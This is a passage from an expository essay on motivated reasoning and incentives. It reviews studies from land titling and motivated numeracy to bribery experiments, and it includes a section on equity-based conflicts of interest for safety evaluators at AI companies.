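| People can succeed without the support of a large group | 32% | 44% | 44% |
| Money is important for happiness | 49% | 67% | 67% |
| People who work hard end up better off | 74% | 79% | 73% |
| Other people can be trusted | 30% | 41% | 48% |

The difference on hard work could be due to chance, but the other three are larger. The interviewers did not know which families had titles, so they can't have steered the answers, and the families had no obvious reason to lie. But nobody paid the families for accuracy, and the question of whether money brings happiness has no known correct answer to check theirs against.

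A title gives a family a stake in private property, which might make it pleasant to think well of a society that protects it. It also changes what the family experiences. Galiani and Schargrodsky (2005) found that families with titles spent more on their houses and their children got a better education, although the parents earned no more from work. A couple who have built an extra room themselves have learned something about what people can do on their own.

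Di Tella and colleagues tried to account for some of this by adjusting for income, education and house size, and the differences hardly changed. But a property title brings other experiences that are harder to measure. For example, a family that no longer fears eviction may find it easier to trust strangers, without any wish to see the world differently.

Some of the answers are hard to explain as lessons from experience. These families got their land through an organised occupation and an act of the provincial government, which is unlikely to have taught them that people can succeed without a large group. The theory that people believe what is convenient also has trouble, because a family that has risen in the world might like to think that hard work pays, and that belief changed least. The study is good evidence that ownership changed what people said they believed, but it doesn't show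 whether this was because owners had a new motive or because their lives had changed.

### Voters who were given shares

For their 2019 study *Valuing Peace*, the economists Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo gave randomly chosen voters Israeli or Palestinian financial assets before Israel's 2015 election and rewarded them for trading these for up to seven weeks. They sent no political messages. By their own account, the people who received assets became more likely to vote for parties that supported the peace process.

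The voters were not voting to make money, since a single vote was very unlikely to bring about a peace deal. For the same reason, a vote is weaker evidence of what someone believes than a house purchase is.

Jha and Shayo think the assets worked mainly by teaching people about the economic risks of conflict. Recipients became more aware of those risks, as one might expect of people who had started following share prices. On this reading, the stake led people to pay attention to different facts, from which they drew a reasonable conclusion. Wishful thinking could still have played a part, since shareholders may enjoy believing that peace is possible and would make their shares more valuable.

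If attention is the main explanation, the voters learned more about the economy but perhaps no more about the security risks of making concessions. A financial stake can therefore leave someone with beliefs that are true but one-sided.

### Managers who had already seen their results

David Huffman, Collin Raymond and Julia Shvets studied managers competing in tournaments. The managers already knew their rankings, so a lack of information can't explain why they stayed overconfident. If they had simply forgotten their past results, we would expect them to underestimate those results about as often as they overestimated them. Instead, they tended to remember doing better than they had, which suggests that a motive influenced their memories.

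But the study doesn't show that the prize money made the managers remember their results as better than they were. All of them were competing under the same system, so the researchers could not compare them with people who had nothing to win. Most people like to think they are good at their job, whether or not it pays a bonus. A competition for bonuses may also attract people who already expect to win, and they might have misremembered their results just as much on a flat salary.

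## Whether intelligence protects against it

The managers who remembered their rankings as better than they were and the bankers who bought bigger houses shortly before the crash all had demanding jobs. The abilities those jobs required did not prevent these mistakes, though the cleverest managers and bankers may still have done better than the rest. To test whether ability helps, researchers measure cognitive sophistication, which covers intelligence, skill with numbers and the habit of checking one's first thought. They compare the biases of people with high and low scores.

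Intelligence might reduce the bias, because better reasoners notice more errors, including errors that suit them. Baker, Patel and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting politically-charged numerical information*, point out that numerate people have the skill to read unwelcome data correctly, while people who lack it may fall back on what they already believe. For example, an insurance agent who can't compare the returns on two policies may just repeat what the training course said, while one who can will see which policy returns more.

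But a better reasoner also finds more excuses, so ability might increase the bias. The numerate agent can think of tax rules, the client's lack of self-discipline and several other reasons why the comparison doesn't apply. Taber and Lodge found this pattern when they studied how people judge political arguments. The politically knowledgeable were the most biased, as Taber and Lodge had predicted on the grounds that knowledge helps people argue against unwelcome facts.

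Another possibility is that intelligence makes no difference. What people want to be true can affect which questions they ask and when they stop looking, while intelligence tests measure how well they answer the questions they are given. Or intelligence may help people criticize a belief they want to hold as much as it helps them make excuses for it.

Greater accuracy doesn't necessarily mean less bias, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose one person judges policies correctly 90% of the time when the truth is good for their pay and 70% of the time when it isn't, while a less able colleague manages 70% and 50%. The first person is more accurate in both situations, but the two are equally biased, since each is 20 points more accurate when the truth benefits them.

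### The skin cream and the gun ban

The best-known evidence that ability increases bias comes from an experiment by the Yale law professor Dan Kahan and his colleagues. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), they tested the numeracy of 1,111 American adults and showed each person a table of results from an invented study. In one version, the study was about a new cream for skin rashes.

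| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Patients who did not | 107 | 21 |

Participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or to get worse than people who didn't. Most people take one of two shortcuts, both of which make the cream seem to work. They compare the 223 users who got better with the 75 users who got worse, or with the 107 non-users who got better.

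Both shortcuts ignore that far more patients used the cream than went without it. Of the 298 users, 223 (74.8%) got better, compared with 107 of the 128 non-users (83.6%). The patients who used the cream therefore did worse. The researchers had picked the numbers so that both shortcuts would give the wrong answer.

A second version swapped the column headings, so that the data showed the cream helped, though at first glance it seemed to do harm. In the other two versions, the same numbers were counts of cities where crime had risen or fallen, with or without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. Each participant saw only one version.

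Overall, 59% of the answers were wrong. Politics made no real difference to how people read the skin cream tables, and numeracy helped a lot. Among roughly the top tenth on the numeracy test, 75% of those who saw a skin cream table got the right answer, compared with 57% of those who saw a gun ban table. Liberal Democrats tended to be right when the figures showed that bans reduced crime, and conservative Republicans when the figures showed that bans increased it.

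In Kahan and colleagues' statistical model, people who had answered three numeracy questions correctly were 25 percentage points more likely to read the gun table correctly when the right answer suited their politics. Among people who had answered seven correctly, the gap was 45 points. The next table shows how much the more numerate gained over the less numerate.

| Advantage of numerate participants | Right answer suited their politics | Right answer did not |
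|---|---|---|
| Conservative Republicans | 21 points | 3 points |
| Liberal Democrats | 32 points | 11 points |

The researchers attributed this to identity-protective cognition, the tendency to keep beliefs that mark a person as a loyal member of a group. They argue that on a question like gun control, their group's approval often matters more to people than accuracy. People who reason better have the same incentive to keep these beliefs and, on this view, are better able to act on it.

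Even so, the numerate participants did no worse than the others on either kind of table. The gap widened because they did much better when the right answer was welcome but only slightly better, if at all, when it wasn't.

The estimate is also rough. The difference between the two gaps was 20 points, with a margin of error of 16, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 36. Only about a hundred participants scored seven or more on the numeracy test, and about half of them saw a gun ban table.

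### Better arithmetic or more bias?

Kahan and colleagues think that the numerate participants calculated only when they had a reason to. For example, a supporter of gun control might see a table that seems at first glance to show that bans increase crime, when the figures really show that they reduce it. The supporter dislikes the apparent result and checks the figures, and a numerate supporter finds the right answer. If the figures really show that bans increase crime, the table seems at first to show that they reduce it, and the supporter accepts this without checking.

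If this account is right, numerate people need not be more biased than anyone else. Suppose that everyone checks 70% of unwelcome first impressions but only 20% of welcome ones, and that anyone who doesn't check gets the answer wrong. The gap between welcome and unwelcome answers is then

gap = a × (u − w)

where u and w are the chances of checking an unwelcome and a welcome impression, and a is the chance of getting the sum right after deciding to do it. If a is 0.9 for a numerate person and 0.5 for a less numerate one, the gaps are 0.9 × 0.5 = 45 points and 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 points. These made-up inputs reproduce the experiment's two gaps, although everyone in the example is equally reluctant to check good news. (Real participants got more answers right than this, partly because some people who don't calculate guess correctly.)

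The philosophers Glüer-Pagin and Spectre (2024) go further in *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, arguing that this mechanism involves no motivated reasoning. Kahan defines motivated reasoning as giving evidence more or less weight depending on whether it suits one's group. Numerate participants who checked an unwelcome impression didn't do this, because they worked out the percentages correctly, just as they would have done for the skin cream. Those who didn't check relied on the same shortcut that most people use for any table of this sort. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre see a motive to reason, and perhaps a motive not to, but no distortion of the reasoning itself.

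The dispute is partly about what "motivated reasoning" means. If it means any reasoning influenced by a wish, then checking only bad news clearly counts. The students who solved Dawson's logic puzzle reasoned well, but they did so mainly when its hypothesis threatened them.

Glüer-Pagin and Spectre also found a problem with the explanation. Numerate people worked out the skin cream percentages even though nothing about the cream threatened them, so the absence of a threat can't explain why they failed to calculate when the gun figures looked pleasing. They may have feared that a closer look would spoil the good news, but the experiment did not test this.

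### Attempts to repeat the result

Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, reported that their participants were biased, but that the more numerate were no more biased than the rest. Kahan objected to their calling this a failure to replicate his result. *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), a post on a statistics blog, reproduces emails from the dispute. Kahan pointed out that the new study was much smaller than his, with 55 participants, and that they varied too little in numeracy and politics, since almost all were liberals. One of the two researchers replied that each participant had solved more problems than Kahan's had, and that a small sample alone would not explain why the results pointed in the opposite direction to Kahan's.

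Kahan's argument was stronger. Giving each person more problems shows more clearly how that person reasons, but it can't show how conservatives reason if hardly any took part. Kahan and his colleague Ellen Peters also repeated the original experiment with 1,596 people and found the effect again.

Larger studies by other researchers have been less favourable. Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, fixed their analysis in advance so that they could not later pick one that gave the result they wanted. They did not find good evidence for the effect. In some of the data, people favoured answers that suited their views regardless of numeracy, and in other parts only the most numerate did.

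For *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020) recruited mainly British participants and replaced the gun ban with a stricter entry policy meant to prevent radicalisation among immigrants. Participants' political values affected how they read the table, but the researchers found no sign that the effect was greater among more numerate participants. They had planned to recruit 1,600 people but ran out of money at 746, so they could have missed a modest difference. The average participant also got more than five of the seven numeracy questions right, which made it hard to tell good reasoners from very good ones. Everyone also spent about ten minutes researching the topic or a related one before seeing the table, which might have changed how they approached it.

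Researchers disagree on how many replications have succeeded. Connor and colleagues counted four successes before their own study, including Kahan's repeat. Three years later, another team credited only one independent group with a success, against six failures and three mixed results. They disagree partly about what counts as a success. Connor's team wrote that they had reproduced the "motivated numeracy effect", meaning that people misread figures that clashed with their values. The later team listed the same study as a failure because the bias was no larger among numerate people. Only the finding about numerate people bears on whether ability makes the bias worse.

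That later team, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, ran the most informative test so far. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (2023), they studied 2,355 Americans from a panel chosen to represent the whole population. Before starting, they checked with a researcher from the original study that the panel would address earlier complaints about unrepresentative samples. Each participant saw a table with the original study's numbers, presented as data on one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes.

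People were biased, in that they were 9.3 percentage points more likely to get the right answer when it suited their politics. But the same increase in numeracy helped about equally in both cases, raising the chance of a right answer by 11.1 points when the answer suited their politics and by 11.0 points when it didn't.

On gun control, the original topic, the pattern was if anything reversed. The less numerate half of participants did 19 points better when the answer suited them, compared with 2 points for the more numerate half, though chance could explain the difference. Only the tax question gave a pattern like Kahan's, and that was not statistically significant either. With five topics, chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about 30% of the time.

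The gap didn't grow with skill at arithmetic, although it should have under the simple formula above, in which ability multiplies the effect of selective checking. There are at least two possible reasons. More numerate people may check welcome figures more often than others. Or less numerate people may guess in their own side's favour when they can't work out the answer, which would add to their bias and hide any growth in the gap among the most numerate.

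Not every political topic produces a bias. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022) tested 1,114 people on tables about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and other pandemic topics, and Democrats and Republicans read them about equally well. *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication* (Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres) found surprisingly little partisan disagreement across a range of contested scientific issues, and only weak evidence that more sophisticated partisans disagreed more.

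### Is it a motive or a prior belief?

*Bayesian or biased?* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) reports that in many polls, the most educated, numerate or analytical Democrats and Republicans disagree most about questions such as the causes of climate change, the risks of fracking and whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction in 2003. Such results had given researchers good reason to suspect that ability makes people more likely to believe what they want to. But educated people also read more, and much of what they read comes from their own side, so they could end up further apart without wanting any particular answer.

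The same problem affects the experiments. People who support gun control usually already believe that it reduces crime, so a table that clashes with their politics also clashes with what they expect. Tappin and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Kahan that used a short test of whether people check their first answer. He told some participants that people who accept climate change score higher on the test, and others that sceptics do. Participants thought the test more valid when their own side had supposedly done better, and those with high scores showed this most strongly. Either a motive or a prior belief could explain this result. Someone who already thinks the evidence for climate change is overwhelming would expect careful thinkers to accept it, and would have some reason to doubt a test on which sceptics scored higher. If careful thinkers pay more attention to clashes between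 new information and their beliefs, they will look more biased than other people even if no motive is involved.

To separate the two, Tappin and colleagues measured people's beliefs before and after giving them new information. Participants judged how likely 16 political claims were to be true, for example that wages had risen during Barack Obama's second term. After each judgement, they saw the word "true" or "false", knowing it would be correct two times in three. They later judged the claims again.

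Because the researchers knew what each person believed beforehand and how reliable the information was, they could calculate what an unbiased person would conclude. Someone who thinks a claim 60% likely and then sees "true" should move to

(0.6 × 2/3) / (0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/3) = 75%

and someone who sees "false" should move down to 43%. A partisan who goes to 85% after welcome news and only to 55% after unwelcome news is biased, whatever they believed at the start.

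In two studies of this kind, participants who did better on the test of whether people check their first answer ended up closer to the unbiased figure, and there was little evidence that they leaned more towards their own party. This is good evidence against the idea that clever people are always more partisan. However, the information participants received was a single word, which left them little to dispute. Someone who is good at finding excuses would find more to dispute in a long newspaper article, and Tappin and colleagues acknowledge that the type of information may matter.

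The same three researchers then returned to Kahan's kind of experiment in *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2021), adjusting for what people already believed about each issue. Political identity still affected people's judgements, but no more among the sophisticated than among others. Prior beliefs, however, had more influence on the more sophisticated. That would explain how earlier experiments could find more "motivated" reasoning among clever people who were really relying more on what they thought they knew.

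Stagnaro and colleagues could not confirm this last finding, since prior beliefs affected numerate and less numerate participants about equally in their sample. Identity and prior beliefs did each have an effect. After adjusting for prior beliefs, people were still 8 points more likely to get the right answer when it suited their politics. The prior beliefs they measured therefore don't fully explain the bias, though a few survey questions can't capture everything a person believes about a topic.

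Prior beliefs also seem to affect how people judge verbal arguments. *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) describes three recent experiments in which people's existing views on a topic affected their ratings of arguments more than the arguments' quality did. As with older studies of this kind, the reason could be bias or reasonable doubt.

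### Myside bias and the bias blind spot

In experiments published in 2007, long before Stagnaro's study, the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West found that more intelligent students showed almost as much myside bias as the rest. Myside bias is the tendency to judge evidence and arguments more kindly when they favour one's own side. Stanovich and West asked more than 1,400 university students to judge disputed factual claims connected with their sex, their religious beliefs, and whether they smoked or drank. Smokers were less willing than non-smokers to accept that second-hand smoke is harmful, and heavier drinkers played down the dangers of alcohol.

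These results are useful because most of them don't involve party politics. A smoker has a personal reason to think smoke does other people little harm, much as an insurance agent has a reason to think well of a policy. But the prior-belief objection applies here too, since smokers may have grown up among other smokers who seemed healthy. The students had also all got into university, so the results don't show what happens among people of lower ability.

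Stanovich and West found this surprising because intelligent people avoid many other reasoning errors. They concluded that we can learn little from an intelligence test about whether someone can judge their own side fairly.

A later study by West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) examined the bias blind spot, the tendency to see oneself as less biased than other people. Students read descriptions of common reasoning errors and rated how prone they and others were to each. Most thought they were less prone than other people, and the students with higher cognitive ability showed, if anything, a slightly larger blind spot. The study is sometimes cited as proof that clever people are more biased, but it measured how biased people think they are compared with others, not how biased they are.

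The study measures the blind spot by comparing people's ratings of themselves with their ratings of the average student. It doesn't compare either rating with the truth, so it doesn't show that clever people make more of the errors. Suppose the average student makes a certain error 50% of the time. A clever student who makes it 40% of the time, and knows this, will correctly rate herself as less prone than average, which is scored as a blind spot of 10 points. A student who makes the error 60% of the time but rates himself as average has no blind spot by this measure, though he underestimates his error rate by 10 points. West and his co-authors also found that people without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the errors.

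David Mandel and colleagues (2022) tested three explanations for the blind spot. People with large blind spots may really be less biased, may trust introspection too much, or may be responding to how the researchers asked the questions. The two experiments, with 1,057 people and 18 biases, showed a strong blind spot and gave the most support to the third explanation. Part of the blind spot may therefore come from the questionnaire rather than from how people see themselves.

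The blind spot research does support the more modest conclusion that clever people are no readier than others to admit a bias. The forensic experts who thought their colleagues were biased, but not themselves, would not have been unusual among clever people.

The best-supported of the three possibilities is that ability leaves political bias roughly unchanged. Cleverer people give more accurate answers, but in most of these studies they lean towards their own side about as much as others do. Ability may shrink the bias in a few cases, as it seemed to for gun control in Stagnaro's study, but not reliably enough to count as protection. The claim that ability makes the bias worse depends heavily on Kahan's experiments, and independent researchers have mostly failed to find the same pattern. The claim could still be true of a few topics, or of people who know a lot about politics, since political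 knowledge isn't the same as reasoning ability.

### When money or rank is at stake

A partisan loses almost nothing by misreading a table about crime, so results about politics may not apply to someone whose income is at stake. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* (2024) notes that numerate people tend to make better decisions about their own money and health, even when researchers control for general intelligence. But people benefit from being right in those decisions, whereas an insurance agent on commission may earn more by being wrong about a policy. Very little research has examined whether ability helps in that situation.

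Researchers have sometimes offered money in the numeracy experiments. Stagnaro's list of failed replications includes a 2022 study of how incentives affected people's reading of figures about Covid. But paying people to read a table correctly is quite different from paying them a commission for one particular reading.

The self-deception experiments that used intelligence tests did measure ability, but they don't show whether it protects people either. Participants wanted to believe they had done well on the test, so high scorers mostly got good news and low scorers mostly got bad news. A high scorer who judged himself accurately may have had no reason to deceive himself. To find out whether ability helps, researchers would need to measure it with one test and offer the reward for something else.

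Studies of auditors, forensic experts and bankers show that training and the ability to enter a profession don't remove the bias. But nearly everyone in these samples is well educated, and without a separate measure of ability, we can't tell whether the cleverest auditors were less affected than the others. The more experienced debaters showed a smaller shift in their factual beliefs, but we can't infer from this that intelligence has the same effect.

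The experiment with paid advisers would be easy to adapt to test this. Researchers could give each adviser a numeracy test, then tell half of them about the commission before they looked at the two lotteries and the other half afterwards. In the original experiment, advisers who learned about the commission early were about 30 percentage points more likely to recommend the lottery that paid it. A smaller gap among numerate advisers would suggest that ability protects them, while a larger one would suggest that it helps them find excuses.

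Such a study would have to be fairly large, which may be one reason such studies are so rare. Suppose the early news raised the share of biased recommendations by 20 percentage points among the less numerate half of advisers and by 40 among the more numerate half. Researchers would need about 700 advisers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the increases were 25 and 35 points, they would need about four times as many.

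## What a person's incentives say about whether they are right

Research on commissions and careers shows how rewards shift opinions on average, but a client has to decide whether to believe one insurance agent. The client might reason that whole life insurance is probably a bad buy because the agent gains by praising it. Many philosophers would call this the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by its source instead of the evidence for it. Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel discussed the fallacy in a 1934 logic textbook.

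The charge is partly right. An insurance agent's commission has no effect on what a policy pays out. If the agent calculates the returns on two policies, the arithmetic is right or wrong regardless of who did it, and a client who can check it doesn't need to know about the commission.

But clients can't check everything. They have to take the agent's word, for example, that people like them rarely manage to save on their own. How much they should trust this claim depends on how often the agent would make it if it were false, and a commission affects how often that would happen.

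Worsnip argues in *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory* that motives can also matter when someone gives arguments. A clever rationalisation may contain no obvious error but give one consideration too much weight, which is hard to prove because nobody can say exactly how much weight is right.

Weak arguments from someone with a stake in a claim can also be evidence against it. An insurance agent who has spent ten years looking for reasons to buy whole life insurance has probably found the best ones, so if those are weak, there may be no good ones.

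### What an interested expert's word is worth

Suppose a listener thinks a product is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and asks an expert. A disinterested expert says "safe" in 90% of cases where the product is safe and in 10% of cases where it isn't. An interested expert, who earns more if the product sells, says "safe" in 99% and 60% of those cases. Because the listener started from even odds, the chance that the product is safe after hearing "safe" is

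s / (s + u)

where s is how often the expert says "safe" about safe products and u is how often the expert says it about unsafe ones. For the interested expert this is 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.60), or 62%. The same expert says "unsafe" about 40% of unsafe products and only 1% of safe ones, so after a warning the chance of danger is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.01), or about 98%.

| | Disinterested expert | Interested expert |
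|---|---|---|
| Says "safe" when the product is safe | 90% | 99% |
| Says "safe" when the product is unsafe | 10% | 60% |
| Chance that it is safe after the expert says "safe" | 90% | 62% |
| Chance that it is unsafe after the expert says "unsafe" | 90% | 98% |

An expert's motive to call a product safe makes their reassurance less informative, but it is still slight evidence that the product is safe. To conclude from it that the product is probably unsafe, a listener would need some reason to think that the expert praises bad products more often than good ones. That can happen, for example, if a company pays for endorsements only when a product won't sell without them.

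The calculation is the same whether the expert is lying or mistaken, because the listener needs to know only how often the expert says "safe" when that is true and how often when it is false.

If ten experts with a stake in the answer all say "safe" and their mistakes are independent, the chance that the product is safe rises above 99%. But people with the same employer often share the same rewards and the same ambiguous evidence. If whatever misleads one of them misleads them all, ten experts provide no more evidence than one, and the chance stays at 62%.

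Experts with opposite interests are more useful. Suppose a second expert gains by warning people, and is as biased towards "unsafe" as the first is towards "safe". If each gives the answer that benefits them, their answers cancel out and the listener is back at even odds. If both say "safe", and they judged independently, the chance that the product is safe is over 98%.

In real life, nobody gives us these percentages. The insurance agents in India usually gave the wrong advice to customers who needed term insurance, while the auditors were only slightly biased towards their clients. A listener who discounts the word of everyone with a stake by the same amount will probably trust some of them too much and others too little.

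### Learning that one's own belief pays

Suppose an agent who sincerely believes in whole life insurance reads about these studies and realises that the belief is profitable. Should the agent become less confident in it?

Philosophers treat this as a question about irrelevant influences. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova, 2018) defines these as factors that don't bear on the truth of what we believe. One of its examples is upbringing, since a liberal might have been less liberal if raised in a different household. A commission is also an irrelevant influence.

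White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, doubts that discovering an irrelevant influence on a belief matters much in itself. According to Worsnip, White points out that he would not believe that David Hume was born in 1711 if he had never studied philosophy. His having studied philosophy has no bearing on when Hume was born, yet it gives him no reason to doubt the date. White also compares a dispute in which opinions are scattered at random with one in which they match people's backgrounds or interests. He thinks the second gives people no more reason to doubt themselves than the first. He thinks such a discovery should at most lead people to look at the evidence again.

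Worsnip replies that the two kinds of influence are different. White's study of philosophy is no reason to think that White reasoned badly about Hume. But motivated reasoning produces convenient beliefs, and it often leads people to misjudge their evidence. So the convenience of a belief is some evidence that the case for it is weaker than it seems. When opinions in a dispute match people's interests, both sides have probably reasoned badly, whereas random disagreement suggests at most that one side has.

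White does accept that you should worry in one unusual case, where you discover that a coin toss inside your head decides one of your moral beliefs. White thinks this discovery is troubling because it shows that you weren't reasoning at all. Worsnip changes the example so that the coin toss starts a process of reasoning that always ends at the conclusion the coin picked. This seems just as troubling, and it is much closer to motivated reasoning.

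Debating competitions come close to Worsnip's version, because Schwardmann's debaters were assigned their sides at random, and the two sides' factual beliefs then moved about seven percentage points apart. If a debater knows this and thinks a claim that helps her side is 55% likely to be true, she should probably lower her estimate to 51% or 52%, since each side accounts for about half of the gap.

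Other philosophers argue that only the evidence about the policies should matter to the agent. If the evidence supports whole life insurance, the agent should keep believing in it, and if it doesn't, the agent should already have stopped. Eyal Tal argues more generally that people should ignore information suggesting that a belief is irrational, because it is misleading if the belief is rational and superfluous if it isn't.

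But, as Worsnip says, the agent doesn't know which of the two cases applies. Someone who always judged evidence perfectly could ignore the commission, but nobody judges that well. Looking at the evidence again may not help much, because the same bias can affect the second look.

Suppose an insurance agent is 80% confident that whole life policies suit most clients, but thinks there is an even chance that the commission has distorted this confidence and the evidence supports only 40%. A sensible estimate would then be roughly 60%, halfway between the two. If the agent thought the chance of distortion was only one in ten, it would be 76%.

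Worsnip also argues, more controversially, against the rule "keep your belief if the evidence really supports it". People who try to follow it will keep nearly all their beliefs, because motivated reasoners think the evidence is on their side. He takes this as a reason to think the rule is false, since he holds that the truth of a rule of reasoning depends partly on how well it serves our purposes. Many philosophers would say that a rule can be true and still be hard to follow. Even if those philosophers are right, the agent's doubts about their own judgement are enough reason to be less confident.

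In *How Irrelevant Influences Bias Belief* (2015), Yuval Avnur and Dion Scott-Kakures also argue that people should respond to such discoveries. Worsnip reports that they see the discovery as an "undercutting defeater", which weakens the link between evidence and a conclusion without supporting the opposite conclusion. For example, learning that a red light is shining on a wall gives you less reason to think the wall is red, but doesn't show that it is white. Likewise, learning about the commission doesn't show that the policy is bad. Avnur and Scott-Kakures concede that the agent's evidence may support the belief as strongly as before, but they think the agent loses the right to claim that the belief is properly based on that evidence. Worsnip thinks they concede too much.

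A convenient belief can still be well supported. Vaccine researchers would lose their careers if vaccines didn't work, but they also have excellent evidence that they work. The timing of a belief also matters. Some of the Canadian financial advisers held theirs before they earned commissions, so the commissions can't have created it.

### Accusing other people

Accusing someone else of motivated reasoning is risky, because the accuser usually sees only that the opinion suits the person who holds it. Ellis (2022), in *Motivated reasoning and the ethics of belief*, asks whether motivated reasoning is always a fault and, if so, what is wrong with it. Some cases are hard to classify. Someone may read only studies that favour their view but judge them fairly, and philosophers disagree about whether that is irrational. Wanting a conclusion to be true may also lead someone to accept an argument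 that happens to be sound.

Ellis is also interested in what he calls "motivated micro-processes", in which a wish affects reasoning only slightly. A person might call an objection "fairly weak" when "moderately strong" would be more accurate. Neither that person nor an observer is likely to notice a shift this small or be able to prove it. In a book in progress, Ellis argues that we have weak grounds for our habits of diagnosing motivated reasoning in other people and judging them for it.

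Such accusations are also easy to reverse. Worsnip suspects that some philosophers deny that the origins of beliefs matter because the denial protects convenient beliefs of their own. They could reply that his view is convenient for anyone who would rather question opponents' motives than answer their arguments.

### Equity at AI companies

People who disagree about the dangers of artificial intelligence often accuse each other of being biased by their incentives. Adam Scholl, who worries about those dangers, has argued that nearly all staff at AI companies have an extreme conflict of interest, including the people who judge whether a new model is safe to release. Much of their pay is company equity, which would probably lose value if the company stopped releasing models. Scholl thinks companies should pay these evaluators in cash.

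Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agrees with Scholl about cash but described the strongest objection he knew of. Evaluators who own equity lose money by raising the alarm, so colleagues have more reason to believe them. Colleagues may also be more willing to listen to people who are paid like everyone else.

In the earlier example, the interested expert warns about 20 of the 50 unsafe products and the disinterested expert about 45. If managers halt a release only when they are at least 95% sure of danger, they act on all 20 of the interested expert's warnings but none of the disinterested expert's, which leave them only 90% sure. If managers act at 80%, the disinterested expert stops more than twice as many unsafe products as the interested expert, but also stops five of the 50 safe ones. Equity could therefore make warnings more convincing but rarer. Greenblatt said that a key question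 is how much of the problem is evaluators failing to warn and how much is companies failing to heed warnings.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had to consider his own incentives when he joined Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and Scholl asked why he felt comfortable taking equity. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real and that refusing the equity would remove much of it, though he noted that a cash salary can bias people too. He decided to accept the equity for now and reconsider later, because it would allow him to donate and give him and his family more freedom. He also planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave the company or see the equity lose value.

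Another Anthropic employee wrote that he had never noticed his equity affecting what he argued for at work, and that his social surroundings probably biased him far more. That he noticed no effect is weak evidence, given the bias blind spot. His claim about social surroundings has some support, since the agents in Moore's experiments leaned towards their clients even when paid a flat fee. If he is right, paying evaluators in cash instead of equity would remove only part of the problem.

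Staff could also hold convenient beliefs without anyone changing their mind. The online essay *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* describes a hypothetical company that must choose between a 10% chance of destroying the world and a certain loss of market share. People's estimates of the danger vary, and if the company hires only those who think it is acceptably low, its staff will sincerely support the risky choice, even though they would oppose it if they knew the true figure. A commenter who appears to work at OpenAI called selective hiring "very real", because many people who worry about extinction refuse to join and others leave under the stress. So if staff at an AI company agree that its plans are safe, that may partly reflect who was willing to work there.

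People who warn about AI have incentives too. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns that AI could cause human extinction, has paid its founder Eliezer Yudkowsky $600,000 a year. A critic argued that the money would stop if Yudkowsky announced that the risk was very low. His defenders say that he could earn as much doing something else. That is the right comparison, because an incentive depends on how much more a person can earn by holding one opinion than another, rather than on the size of the salary. Yudkowsky also says that he once received a gift of cryptocurrency, partly so that he would feel freer to change his mind.

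On the other side, Matthew Barnett, who co-founded Mechanize, a company that wants to speed up AI, accepts that he stands to profit far more from his views than Yudkowsky does from his. But he says he has argued for them since at least 2023, before he planned to start an AI company. If so, the company didn't create his views, though people with such views are the most likely to start such a company.

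When both sides profit from what they say, we can learn little from their interests about who is right. We learn more when someone gives up money to disagree. Courts use similar reasoning when they accept second-hand reports of statements that damaged the speaker's interests, on the grounds that people rarely say such things unless they believe them.

According to Axios' *Scoop*, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months because he was worried about the safety of AI. He would have received his first equity if he had stayed another two months. Other researchers, particularly from Google, had resigned over safety after years of work. They presumably already owned their shares, so leaving probably cost them less.

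Coxon's sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere, but he could still be wrong, and his motives may have been mixed. He still owns equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. That equity would lose value if his warning slowed the whole industry, but might gain if it hurt only Anthropic. His post about resigning had over 115 million views, and such attention can be a reward, whether or not he wanted it. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and that he was worried about what the pressure to race might lead to. His resignation is therefore evidence that an insider expects serious danger, not that the company has already behaved badly.

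Coxon's former colleagues who stayed may know as much as he did. Their staying is only weak evidence that they are less worried, because many would have had to give up equity or a good salary to leave.

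## Ways to reduce the distortion and how they have been tested

One way to reduce the distortion is to change the reward, as an AI company would if it paid its safety evaluators in cash instead of equity. Employers and regulators can also keep the reward and control when people learn about it, how they reason, or what they must tell their clients. Researchers have tried all of these approaches, but they have measured what people did more often than what people believed.

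### Changing the reward

Gneezy, Saccardo and van Veldhuizen (2019), in *Bribery*, had two people compete for a prize and let them send money to the referee who chose the winner. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Why Does Bribery Work?* (2019), the competitors wrote jokes and could offer up to $5 each. When referees could keep only the winner's bribe, nearly 90% chose the joke that came with more money. The joke that independent evaluators preferred won just 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When referees could keep both bribes whoever won, the bribes stopped influencing their decisions. An experiment in an Indian market confirmed these results.

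A referee who wanted to return a favour would have preferred the more generous competitor even when keeping both bribes, so the referees were probably acting out of self-interest. (Cancer doctors also keep their lunch whatever they prescribe, but unlike the referees they can hope for another one.)

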